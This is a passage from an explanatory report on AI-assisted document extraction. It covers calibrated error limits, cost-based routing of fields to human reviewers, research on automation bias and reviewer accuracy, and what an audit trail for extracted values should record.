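| FATURA | 5% | 1.4% | 66.6% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| FATURA | 10% | 7.0% | 70.5% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| FATURA | 20% | 18.1% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 81.6% |
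| VRDU | 5% | 0.1% | 35.9% | 67.1% | 41.3% |
| VRDU | 10% | 0.1% | 66.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| VRDU | 20% | 0.2% | 79.7% | 79.6% | 83.8% |

The merged output can exceed Gemini's limit because the system picks the better of two values and so gets more right. The DocILE results are the most relevant to an accounts department because they come from real invoices. Accepting about half the fields with a 10% error rate is a big improvement on stated confidence, but few accounts departments would tolerate that many errors. At a 5% error rate, the system accepts little more than a quarter of the fields.

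Jin and colleagues say they use Learn-then-Test and that the limits are guaranteed, but they give no value for δ and describe no adjustment for clustering. Some of the acceptance rates also look too high for a procedure with a safety margin. On the VRDU advertising orders, Gemini's acceptance rate at the 20% error limit matches the highest possible rate, apart from rounding. This can happen only if the system accepts every correct value and almost exactly 20% of the accepted fields are wrong.

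Learn-then-Test should normally stop earlier. After training, at most about 830 of Gemini's VRDU fields were left for calibration, and the system would have accepted about 660 of them. With δ at 10%, the procedure would require an observed error rate of 17.9% or less, which limits coverage to about 78%. The published rates therefore seem to show where the measured error just met the target, so they are comparable at best to the guarantees in Gurram's table that hold on average. Clustering would weaken them further, since fields on the same invoice probably fail together, as they do on a receipt.

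They also depend on familiar layouts, because the archive of past pages came from the same collections as the test documents. Jin and colleagues argue that new layouts are rare at a bank and that the system will send such documents to a person. The second claim is plausible because an unfamiliar layout lowers the score, but Learn-then-Test doesn't guarantee it. The procedure limits the error rate over the whole mix of documents, so a few pages with new layouts can contain many errors without pushing the overall rate above the limit when thousands of other pages are familiar.

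### What an error target means for a whole document

Even a strict error target for each field can leave many documents with a mistake. FinReporting extracts 18 items from each annual report. If each accepted value has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 17% of reports will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁸). For this reason, *RealDocBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real documents in regulated industries, includes a strict score that counts a record as correct only if every value in it is right.

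The share of reports containing any errors would be 1% if errors always came 18 at a time, and 18% if no report had more than one. The true figure must lie between the two. The more errors cluster in the same reports, the closer it is to 1%, although the affected reports then have more errors each.

An organisation may check a random sample of accepted fields to confirm that the error rate is low, but finding no errors in the sample doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. If a sample of 300 fields contains no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%.

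For each error rate, the following table shows the effect on a report with 18 independent fields and how many fields must be checked without finding an error to show that the rate is no higher.

| Error rate per field | Reports with at least one error | Error-free fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 17% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 2,995 |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the last of these sample sizes and warns that clustering increases it. With a clustering factor of 2, as on Gurram's receipts, showing that the error rate is at most 0.1% takes about 6,000 fields. In the worst case, where the fields of a report are either all right or all wrong, it takes about 3,000 reports. One error in the sample raises the requirement to about 4,700 independent fields. The people checking the sample must also be wrong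 far less than once in a thousand fields, or the audit will mostly measure their mistakes.

A limit on the overall error rate still allows a much higher rate for a single item. Total debt could be wrong in 1% of reports while the average across all 18 items is 0.1%. Setting a separate 95% limit for each item does not give 95% confidence that all 18 limits hold, because there is a good chance that at least one is wrong. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the items solves this, but showing that each item's error rate is at most 0.1% then takes about 5,900 error-free values per item, or 106,000 in total. A more practical plan is to set very strict limits only for the few items where an error would be serious.

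### When the documents change

All these guarantees assume that calibration fields and future fields are drawn at random from the same population. Kotte tested what happens when they aren't, by calibrating thresholds on one dataset, with a target of 10%, and applying them to another. Thresholds for finding names in news articles were applied to social media posts and Wikipedia, and thresholds for trivia questions were applied to questions that people had typed into Google.

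The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, often by a wide margin. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it reached 46% on social media. In the other two transfers, the threshold accepted almost no outputs, so few errors were possible.

This test is extreme because the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new datasets. Even a freshly calibrated threshold would have had to hold back at least a third of the outputs. A bank that receives a new supplier's invoices faces a much smaller change, but the problem also occurs with business documents, such as the unfamiliar shareholder notices in Harikrishnan and colleagues' test.

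Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after each output, and again 14 of 16 transfers missed the target. However, the published formula lowers the threshold when the error rate is too high, which makes the software accept more outputs. If the experiment used the formula as printed, the result is weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general.

A short proof shows a more general limit. If software is told whether a value was right only after accepting it, and the documents may change in any way at any time, the first value it accepts after a change could be wrong, and no adjustment could have prevented that. Kotte's alternative is a monitor that is given the correct answer for every output, including those it holds back. It met the target in all 16 transfers, but in document extraction a person would have to check every field until the monitor had enough evidence.

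An extraction pipeline normally gets feedback only on the fields sent to review, which are mostly the low-scoring ones. Nobody checks the accepted fields, so corrections can stay steady while errors among accepted fields increase. Only checking a random sample of accepted fields can reveal this.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends retesting the system whenever something in the chain changes, including the model, prompt, OCR software, validation rules, threshold or templates, or when language or scan quality changes markedly. Software can detect some of these changes without knowing any correct values, for example by counting pages with unfamiliar layouts. Such a warning is a reason to draw a new sample, but it can't show whether accuracy has fallen. For a target error rate of 0.1%, the new sample must contain at least 3,000 accepted fields.

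## Which fields should people review, and do they catch the errors?

A limit on the error rate applies equally to every field, but a wrong total debt can cost a lender far more than a wrong fax number. To decide which fields people should review, an organisation also has to estimate how much each error would cost and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. Reviewers catch most simple errors but miss many that look plausible, so human review reduces silent errors but doesn't eliminate them.

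### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a field is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error if there is one, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing the field prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so the review pays for itself if

p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L).

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and each check costs $1.50. If an error in the field costs $500, review pays when the chance of error is above 1.50 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.375%. If an error costs only $5, the threshold is 1.50 / (0.8 × 5), or 37.5%.

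Here are four invented fields with the same reviewer and the same cost:

| Field | Chance of error | Loss | Average loss prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt, read from a PDF table | 1% | $500 | $4.00 | Review |
| Total debt, copied from a tagged filing | 0.1% | $500 | $0.40 | Accept |
| Fax number, slightly blurred | 20% | $5 | $0.80 | Accept |
| Fax number, almost illegible | 60% | $5 | $2.40 | Review |

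The software uses a field's impact as well as its uncertainty to set the order of review, because uncertainty alone would send the blurred fax number to a person before the total debt from the PDF. It doesn't use impact alone because people would then have to check every total debt, including those that are almost certainly right.

The rule multiplies the chance of error by an amount of money, so that chance has to come from a calibrated score, not one that only ranks the fields correctly. The loss should include the effects on later calculations. For example, a wrong operating cash flow also makes free cash flow wrong.

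The rule ignores the reviewer's own mistakes. If a reviewer spoils a share h of the right values, and a spoiled value also costs L, the condition becomes

p × d × L − (1 − p) × h × L > c.

When h is 1%, the threshold for the $500 field rises from 0.375% to 1.6%, while the threshold for the $5 field hardly changes. So an important field that is almost certainly right may be safer without a careless review.

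When more fields qualify for review than people can check, it makes sense to start with the fields where a minute of review prevents the largest average loss, and to keep the others labeled as unchecked.

### Why some accepted fields need a random check

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, the chance that a field is wrong. If the score implies a 0.1% chance of error for dates from page footers when 10% of them are wrong, the software accepts them all, and only a random check of accepted fields can reveal the mistake.

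The sample can favor fields where errors would be more serious, as long as every accepted field has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. An analyst can then use those chances to weight the results and estimate the overall error rate.

*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) includes a small check in which people compared 112 records extracted from papers about breaking down PET plastic with the papers themselves. Two automatic graders had both accepted 49 of these records, and all 49 were correct. But even if the sample was random, the true error rate among records that both graders accept could be as high as 6%.

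### How much work goes to people

*GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company Centific that turns clients' guideline documents into instructions for the people who label data. The system extracts rules from the documents, and a language model scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as clarity and completeness. The system approves a rule if its lowest score is at least 4, sends it to a person if the lowest score is 2 or 3, and rejects it if any score is 1. Rules that the extracting model inferred rather than found in the text always go to a person.

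The system extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents. It approved 71.4% of them automatically, sent 28.6% (1,114) to people and rejected none. It also found 113 contradictions for people to resolve and 1,040 gaps in the guidelines, at least some of which needed review. It then used the rules to write 812 finished items, such as job descriptions and quality checklists. It approved only 29.8% of these automatically, sent 52.0% to people and rejected the rest.

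Whether a rule is sent to a person depends on its quality scores and origin, not on how serious an error would be. The scores seem fairly good. Experts labelled 300 rules without seeing the scoring model's results, and the model's precision was 94.1%. If this means that the experts accepted 94.1% of the rules the model approved, an expert might have rejected about 160 of the 2,782 automatically approved rules. Dalmia and colleagues did not measure how accurate the human reviewers were.

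The system also records each rule that a reviewer approves without changes, and uses these approvals to adjust the scoring so that people have less to review. If reviewers approve bad rules out of habit, the adjusted scoring will let more bad rules through. Random checks by someone who hasn't seen the earlier verdict would guard against this.

Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a much larger system in Portugal. Residents had submitted about 80,000 claims, averaging eleven documents each, for money back on home improvements such as new windows and solar panels. GPT-4o extracted details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total. The software then compared these details with the applicant's form and marked each one "No Verification Needed" or "Manual Check".

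Marques and colleagues report that, in a test on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, 76% of fields needed no human intervention. This figure includes fields with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit. A reviewer may spot a misplaced digit easily, but only by looking at the field, and the error could be serious in a financial statement. They also report that 88% of the outputs were accurate, which seems inconsistent with the 76% unless a correct warning counts as accurate even though a person still has to follow it up.

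Reviewers' productivity rose by 20%, a useful gain but much smaller than the 76% might suggest, probably because checking fields is only part of their job. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which may mean that reviewers made fewer mistakes. But this compares the periods before and after the system arrived, so reviewers' growing experience or a different mix of claims could also explain the fall.

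### A simulation of food-aid checks

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states in which payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to choose what staff should check before a payment goes out:

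- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks households by their chance of having a payment error. Staff check selected parts of the riskiest cases, such as income, without knowing where an error might be.
- **AI flags.** A language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies.
- **Both.** Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

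The simulation uses errors from real audits but no actual language model. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the documents and that 80% of its flags are real errors. In the simulation, a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

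Under the routing rule, these assumptions strongly favour checking flags over ordinary checks. At the simulation's labour cost of $40 an hour, checking a flag costs $3.33, so it pays if the error would cost more than about $5 (3.33 / (0.8 × 0.8)). An ordinary check costs $6.67. At an invented error rate of one in ten checked parts, it pays only if the error would cost more than $133 (6.67 / (0.1 × 0.5)).

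Of the 27 states and districts that start at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below the limit, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions about reviewers:

| Assumption | Cost of risk scores alone, relative to both |
|---|---|
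| Main assumptions | About 7 times |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 2.8 times |
| Ordinary checks take 5 minutes, not 10 | 3.5 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes, not 5 | 4.2 times |
| Checking a flag takes 2.5 minutes, not 5 | 8.0 times |

The combined method stayed cheaper in most places under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried. But Chohlas-Wood changed only one assumption at a time, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if flags were neither faster nor more reliable to check. It is also unclear whether a real model could flag errors as well as the simulation assumed.

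The simulation also shows how flags can let errors through. Under the combined method, staff check a case's flags but don't search the rest of the case, so errors without a flag remain. A flagged error also remains if the reviewer wrongly dismisses it, because nobody looks at the case again. When reviewers corrected only 60% of flagged errors, the combined method reached the target in 24 places instead of 26. Searching the unflagged parts of those cases as well brought all 27 places below the limit under the main assumptions, but usually at a higher cost. In document extraction, a reviewer who opens an annual report to check one flagged number may miss a wrong number two rows below.

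### How well do people judge AI suggestions?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check suggested values in a task very close to financial extraction. They recruited 2,784 online workers in the US and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The worker had to judge whether the value was correct. (Emissions reports divide emissions into three "scopes", such as direct emissions and emissions from purchased electricity.)

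No AI produced the suggestions. The researchers wrote them by hand so that they could control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They also varied three conditions at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who rejected a value either had to enter the correct one or didn't.
- Half of the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%.

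Four of the remaining seven suggestions were wrong, and accuracy on these seven was between 66% and 68%. Someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%. The share of errors that people caught depended on the type of error:

| Error in the suggested value | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or scope | 77% |
| Value breaks the definition of the field | 31% |

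Since there were only four errors, each rate may depend as much on the particular table as on the type of error. Another table had a correct suggestion, but workers needed to know two ways of measuring emissions from electricity to recognise that it was correct, and only 21% accepted it.

The middle row is the invented example from earlier, a cash flow error in which the model took 1,097 from the 2024 column. Almost a quarter of the workers missed mistakes of this kind, even with the whole table on the screen. Most people also missed the value that violated the definitions, even though the definitions were on the screen.

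A d of 0.8 in the routing rule is therefore reasonable for wrong digits but far too high for errors of definition. Lowering d to 0.31 raises the threshold for a $500 field from 0.375% to about 1%. For a $5 field the threshold is 97%, so review would hardly ever pay. An expert who knows the definitions may be the better choice, even at a higher cost per check.

Having to enter the correct value made workers reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for the workers' characteristics. Beck and colleagues suggest that if the extra work discourages people from reporting errors, one group could judge the values and another correct them. That makes sense for fields where missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct value,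 but their results don't support it for every field.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the roughly 1,230 who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct values. The sceptics may also have differed from the other workers in ways besides their attitude to AI.

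The experiment can't show how much of the problem is automation bias. No group worked without suggestions, so people might have made just as many mistakes by themselves. The workers also weren't accountants, and more than half of the seven suggestions were wrong. In a pipeline where nearly every value is right, reviewers may well pay less attention.

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite similar error rates for human inspection in other disciplines, from 16.4% to 30.0%. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 fields, the pipeline sent 15 wrong values to reviewers. If the reviewers catch 77% of them, they will approve three or four wrong values.

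### Are gaps easier to review than wrong values?

Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlowExtract* that extraction software should leave out information it is unsure about because, on their reading of research on automation bias, reviewers notice missing information more easily than plausible errors. Their system for reading maintenance flowcharts follows this principle. The connections it reports between boxes are correct 85.5% of the time, but it finds only 54.6% of all connections.

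They did not test reviewers, and the argument depends on how visible the gap is. On a form with a fixed list of fields, an empty field labelled MISSING is hard to overlook. A missing arrow in a crowded flowchart or a missing row in a table of unknown length has no label, so a reviewer can find it only by searching the source.

These omissions are common. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested models that extract data from medical studies and found that the values they returned were mostly right, but every model left out important information. For records with a variable number of entries, reviewers therefore have to look for missing information as well as check the listed values.

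### Where people and models make mistakes

An organisation might let software handle the types of field where models do well and leave the rest to people. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) explored this with 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Three small models and a research assistant each filled in 185 fields per report, and the researchers compared the results with an expert-checked reference.

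The research assistant got 98.4% of the fields right and the best model, gpt-oss-20b, 86.0%. That is about 3 wrong fields per report for the person and 26 for the model. The model's accuracy varied by type of field:

| Type of field | Number of fields | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Numeric | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Choice from a list | 157 | 77.3% |

The model had trouble with negation and with matching different medical terms to the options on a list. The research assistant rarely misunderstood a report. Most of the assistant's errors broke data-entry rules, such as entering a nodule's three dimensions in one field instead of three. Code can detect many of these data-entry errors.

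Li and colleagues conclude that people should focus on the fields that need interpretation and leave dates and numbers to automatic checks. This is sensible but would save little work here, because only 8 of the 185 fields are dates or numbers. It could save much more on a balance sheet, where nearly every field is a number, although numbers taken from the wrong column would still be a problem.

The overall accuracy of 86% also doesn't match the figures for the four types, which average about 78% when weighted by the number of fields. Their simple average is 87%, so the overall figure may give each type similar weight, or the two sets of results may cover different fields. The ranking of the types may still be right.

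### AI-assisted extraction against people alone

The research assistant in the ultrasound test worked alone, so that result doesn't show what happens when a person checks a model's output. The best comparison that includes such checking comes from systematic reviews, which combine the results of all studies on a medical question. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran two processes side by side in six ongoing reviews. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other people did both. The assessors who resolved differences didn't know which process had produced which value.

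The test covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies:

| Measure | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Reported items found correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Returned values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track working time consistently.

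The two-point difference in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The published margins of error, about 0.6 points, match a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent, but errors tend to cluster within a study. The safer conclusion is that the AI-assisted process was faster and about equally accurate. The Claude models were 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model would probably make fewer errors for the person to find.

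Missed items were the most common error in both processes. Even with a person verifying the output, 9% of the items were wrong or missing, so checked data can still be incomplete. These figures compare whole processes and don't show what share of Claude's errors the verifiers caught, which the routing rule requires.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a newer test, now under way, that will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human verifier with a team of two people on 100 medical trials. An assessor will look up the right answer only where the two teams disagree, so the test won't count an error if the verifier accepts Claude's mistake and the human team makes the same one.

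### Two people, one suggestion

Systematic reviews traditionally guard against mistakes by having two people extract the data independently. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania platform that combines this method with language models. A model fills in the form first and attaches a verbatim quotation to each value. Two reviewers then complete the form separately, and each can see the model's values but not the other reviewer's. Anyone who changes a value attaches a new quotation, and a third person settles disagreements.

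This prevents one reviewer from influencing the other, but the model can still influence both. If each reviewer misses 20% of the model's errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when both start from the same suggestion, both miss 12%. The third person resolves only disagreements, so an error that both reviewers accept goes through.

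Kosuri and colleagues haven't measured how accurate reviewers are on their platform, but they compared the models' output with published reviews in which two people had extracted data from every study. They classified 1,003 differences. About 30% were model errors, and in 27% the published data was wrong, blank or incorrectly marked as not reported. These percentages aren't error rates, because the team deliberately chose studies with many differences. A language model also proposed the classifications before an expert checked them, so the expert may have accepted some of its mistakes. Still, the result suggests that some errors remain even after two people extract the data independently and discuss it.

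People's agreement with a model isn't good evidence of accuracy when they have already seen its answer. The Portuguese team also built a tool that drafts summaries of companies' grant applications. For 50 old applications that reviewers had summarised without the tool, the average similarity between the model's summary and the reviewer's was 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the same. For 11 new applications where reviewers could use the draft, it was 0.99. Marques and colleagues interpret the higher score as better alignment and more uniform reviewing. A simpler explanation is that reviewers kept the draft almost unchanged, which could be because it was good or because they didn't look closely.

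To avoid automation bias, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) had people extract comparisons between research methods before GPT-4 checked their work. A person decided every disagreement. The paper did not measure how well this order worked, and it saves no time on the first extraction.

### What does a second entry achieve?

In *double data entry*, two people type in the same data independently, and software compares the results. Garza and colleagues combined the error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

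| Method | Share of values wrong |
|---|---|
| Finding and extracting data from medical records | 6.57% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% |
| One person typing in a form | 0.29% |
| Two people typing in a form | 0.14% |

Entering data a second time seems to halve typing errors, although the figures come from different studies, not a direct comparison. Finding and interpreting the right value in a record is a much larger problem. Error rates there ranged from 0.7% to 27.8%, and the methods for counting errors also varied.

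Double entry can't reveal a mistake that both people make. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that error rates at four research sites were 0.02% to 2.12% of values before correction and 0% afterwards, but the 0% means only that no disagreements remained. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a project on lung-function tests, manual double entry left six errors in 1,100 values. Five were typing errors, including two wrong patient numbers and two wrong dates.

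For an extraction pipeline, the useful version is a *blind second entry*. A person reads the value from the page without seeing the software's value, and code compares the two. The software's value can't bias the person, but a blind entry takes longer than a quick check. Suppose a quick check costs $1.50 and catches 80% of errors, and a blind entry costs $3.00 and catches 95%. If p is the chance that the value is wrong and L is the loss from a missed error, the extra $1.50 is worth spending when p × 0.15 × L is more than $1.50, or when p × L is more than $10. For a field where a missed error would lose $500, the chance of error would have to be above 2%. These catch rates are invented, and an organisation would need to measure its own.

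A model could also provide the second entry. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of two AI tools with data that two people had extracted from 30 articles. The research tool Elicit found 92% of the data, and 92% of what it returned was correct. ChatGPT found 89%, and 91% of what it returned was correct. That may be accurate enough to reveal many of a person's mistakes, but the study didn't measure how accurate a person and a tool would be together.

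### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Several of the usual remedies for careless review have never had a direct test on extracted fields:

| Remedy | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Quotation beside the value | Nothing on whether reviewers catch more errors |
| Blind second entry | Fewer typing errors on forms, in separate studies |
| Separate people for judging and correcting | Only the effect of having to enter a correction |
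| Bonus for accuracy | No meaningful effect in *Bias in the Loop* |
| Planted errors | Nothing on whether they make reviewers more careful |
| Limit on workload | Nothing on extracted fields |

A quotation probably saves time, because the reviewer doesn't have to search the document. It may not make the review more accurate, since the wrong cash flow figure also came with a genuine quotation. It would be better to show the part of the page that contains the value, including the column heading and the statement of units, next to the field's definition and required period. The emissions experiment suggests that some reviewers will still make mistakes, since the workers in it could see the entire table.

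*Planted errors* are wrong values that the organisation deliberately adds to the review queue. Beck and colleagues propose spreading them throughout the task to check whether people detect them. The most immediate use of planted errors is to estimate d. If reviewers find 80 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors should resemble the pipeline's real ones, such as a figure from the wrong year, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. The software must restore the right values before anyone uses the data.

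The case for limiting reviewers' workload is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In the emissions experiment, the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. After adjusting for other differences, slower workers were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values. The experiment's ten tables were too few to show fatigue. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied more on an initial suggestion when they had little time.

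The length of the queue depends largely on the pipeline. If a check costs $1.50 and a reviewer is paid $40 an hour, each check can take two and a quarter minutes. At that rate, the 28 US fields that FinReporting flagged with GPT-4o would take about an hour, and the 180 that it flagged with DeepSeek-Chat almost seven. If only two hours are available, raising the cut-off for p × d × L is safer than asking people to work faster, because hurrying is likely to lower d for every field, including the most important ones. Shorter queues with fewer false alarms may also help keep reviewers' trust. In Portugal, some reviewers lost confidence in the system after seeing mistakes that were mostly minor errors or false alarms.

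## What must the audit trail record, and what does the law ask?

An *audit trail* is a record that lets someone reconstruct how a pipeline produced each value and who changed or approved it. It is most useful when somebody finds a wrong figure months later and an engineer has to work out whether the parser, the model or the reviewer caused the error, and which other fields have the same fault. A complete record makes this possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are correct.

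### What belongs in a field's record

| Item | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|
| Document hash | Shows whether a file is the one that the pipeline read |
| Location on the page | The same number may appear in several places |
| Parser and rule versions | An engineer can find every field that a faulty rule processed |
| Model version, settings and prompt | A change in any of them can change the answer |
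| Raw model answer | Separates the model's mistakes from those of the guardrails |
| Evidence | An auditor can look up the passage |
| Each check, passed or failed | Explains why the software accepted the value or held it back |
| Final value and its origin | It may come from the parser, the model or a person |
| Reviewer, times and what the reviewer saw | Shows who decided, and on what basis |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody can rebuild the file from the hash, so the organisation has to keep the document as well.

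Here is an invented record for the earlier cash flow example. The parser failed, the model returned last year's figure, and a check on the column heading rejected that figure.

```
field                operating cash flow, 2025, in millions
document             annual-report-2025.pdf
document hash        SHA-256 9f3a...c41e
parser               cashflow-rules 4.2.0
parser result        no value, PARSE_ERROR

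model                example-model-2026-02-11, temperature 0
prompt               repair-prompt 11, hash 52b0...7d19
raw answer           REPAIR, 1,097
quotation            "Net cash from operating activities 1,284 1,097"
cell of raw answer   page 61, row 14, column 3

guardrails           version 2.7
  status allows repair     passed
  quotation in filing      passed
  value in quotation       passed
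  column is for 2025       failed (heading is 2024)
effective action     NEED_REVIEW, reason WRONG_PERIOD

reviewer             R-118
shown to reviewer    page image, model's value, quotation
opened               2026-03-09 10:42:07 UTC
decided              2026-03-09 10:43:21 UTC
final value          1,284, entered by reviewer
cell of final value  page 61, row 14, column 2
```

If the record held only the final value and the reviewer's name, nobody could tell that the model had read the wrong column. With the full record, an engineer can search for every other repair that failed the same check. If version 2.6 of the guardrails had no column check, the engineer can also list all the repairs that version accepted and have someone recheck them.

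The record includes the two times because a reviewer who confirms forty fields in a minute has probably not compared them with the page. It also shows that the reviewer saw the model's value, since a suggestion can influence the answer.

In the construction checker built by Mushkani and colleagues, every reference to a PDF must include a document identifier, a short excerpt and a page number. The software rejects any reference with an impossible page number or an empty region before it applies any rules.

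The rules for comparing values need a version number too. Jin and colleagues version theirs in the OCBC system, and the current set is canon-v2. Under canon-v2, two dates match if they share at least two parts, such as the month and the year. This rule handles the many date formats in the test documents well, but it also matches 07/22/2020 with 07/21/2020. A log entry that recorded only "values match" would not show that the dates could differ, which would matter to someone paying invoices.

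The OCBC paper also shows how easily such details get lost. The team asked each model five times per document. The paper describes the reported value as the first answer in one sentence and as the most common answer in another. These usually match, but when they don't, a log of all five answers and the selection rule would show which one was reported.

Records also need identifiers that stay the same over time. GUIDE, Dalmia and colleagues' system for turning guideline documents into instructions, gives every extracted rule a permanent identifier and logs each review decision under it. When a client revises a document, the software matches the new rules to the old ones, so the history isn't lost. But an identifier doesn't show that the source document supports the rule. Dalmia and colleagues report an "evidence rate" of 84.8% for 3,896 rules. If this is the share of rules with a supporting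 passage, about 590 rules have a traceable history but no supporting passage.

A full log creates a privacy problem because the prompt usually contains text from the document. If the document is a medical record, the log holds a second copy of the patient's data. One solution is to keep prompts and raw answers in a separate store with restricted access, and put only their hashes in the general log.

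### The model's answer and the software's decision

The invented record stores the model's answer (REPAIR) separately from the effective action (NEED_REVIEW). The billing prototype by Hölter and colleagues also stores both the model's raw verdict and the verdict that applies after the quotation check. Having both verdicts let them see that most of those the check overturned had been right.

The raw answer can help an engineer diagnose a failure, as in the case where Gemma 4 correctly reported a contradiction without quoting it. The model had also filled in the list of missing details, which its instructions told it to leave empty for a contradiction. The effective verdict was only that the basis for a decision was incomplete. From that verdict alone, an engineer might conclude that the model had misunderstood the notes and look for a better model. The raw answer suggests that the model understood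 the notes but filled in the form badly, which a clearer prompt or a second attempt might fix.

The prototype also records why a verdict is unavailable. In four assessments, the model gave no valid reply even after a retry, and the software logged these as time-outs or errors, separately from missing quotations. If they all had the same code, a time-out caused by a slow server would look like a model error.

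### Complete, repeatable and right

People who call a pipeline "auditable" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The log is complete | Match every value in the output to a record, and look for gaps |
| The run can be repeated | Process the same document again and compare the results |
| The decision was right | Have a person read the value from the page without seeing the pipeline's answer |

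If the guardrails in the cash flow example had no column check, the pipeline would accept last year's figure, 1,097, and log every step. It would probably return 1,097 again if it reprocessed the report. The log would be complete and the run repeatable, even though the figure was for the wrong year.

Completeness also includes protection against later changes. A common method is to link the records in a chain. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the function that calculates a hash, the software stores

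hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

with each record. Anyone who alters or deletes an old record changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to a place that this person can't reach. The chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged. To find those, an auditor has to start from the output and look for values without a record.

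### Do models give the same output twice?

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Even at zero, the same prompt often produces different outputs in practice.

The reason involves rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server groups requests from several users into a batch to save time. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the same batch can give the same result every time, but a request may be in a different batch on the next run. The software may then add the numbers in a different order. If two tokens are almost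 equally probable, the small difference in rounding can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

For document extraction, this suggests that a clearly printed number will usually come back the same. The values most likely to change are those where the model was almost undecided, such as a figure in a badly broken table, and these are also the values an auditor is most likely to ask about.

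The size of the effect varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. The billing test results come from single runs at temperature zero, so they might differ slightly on a second run.

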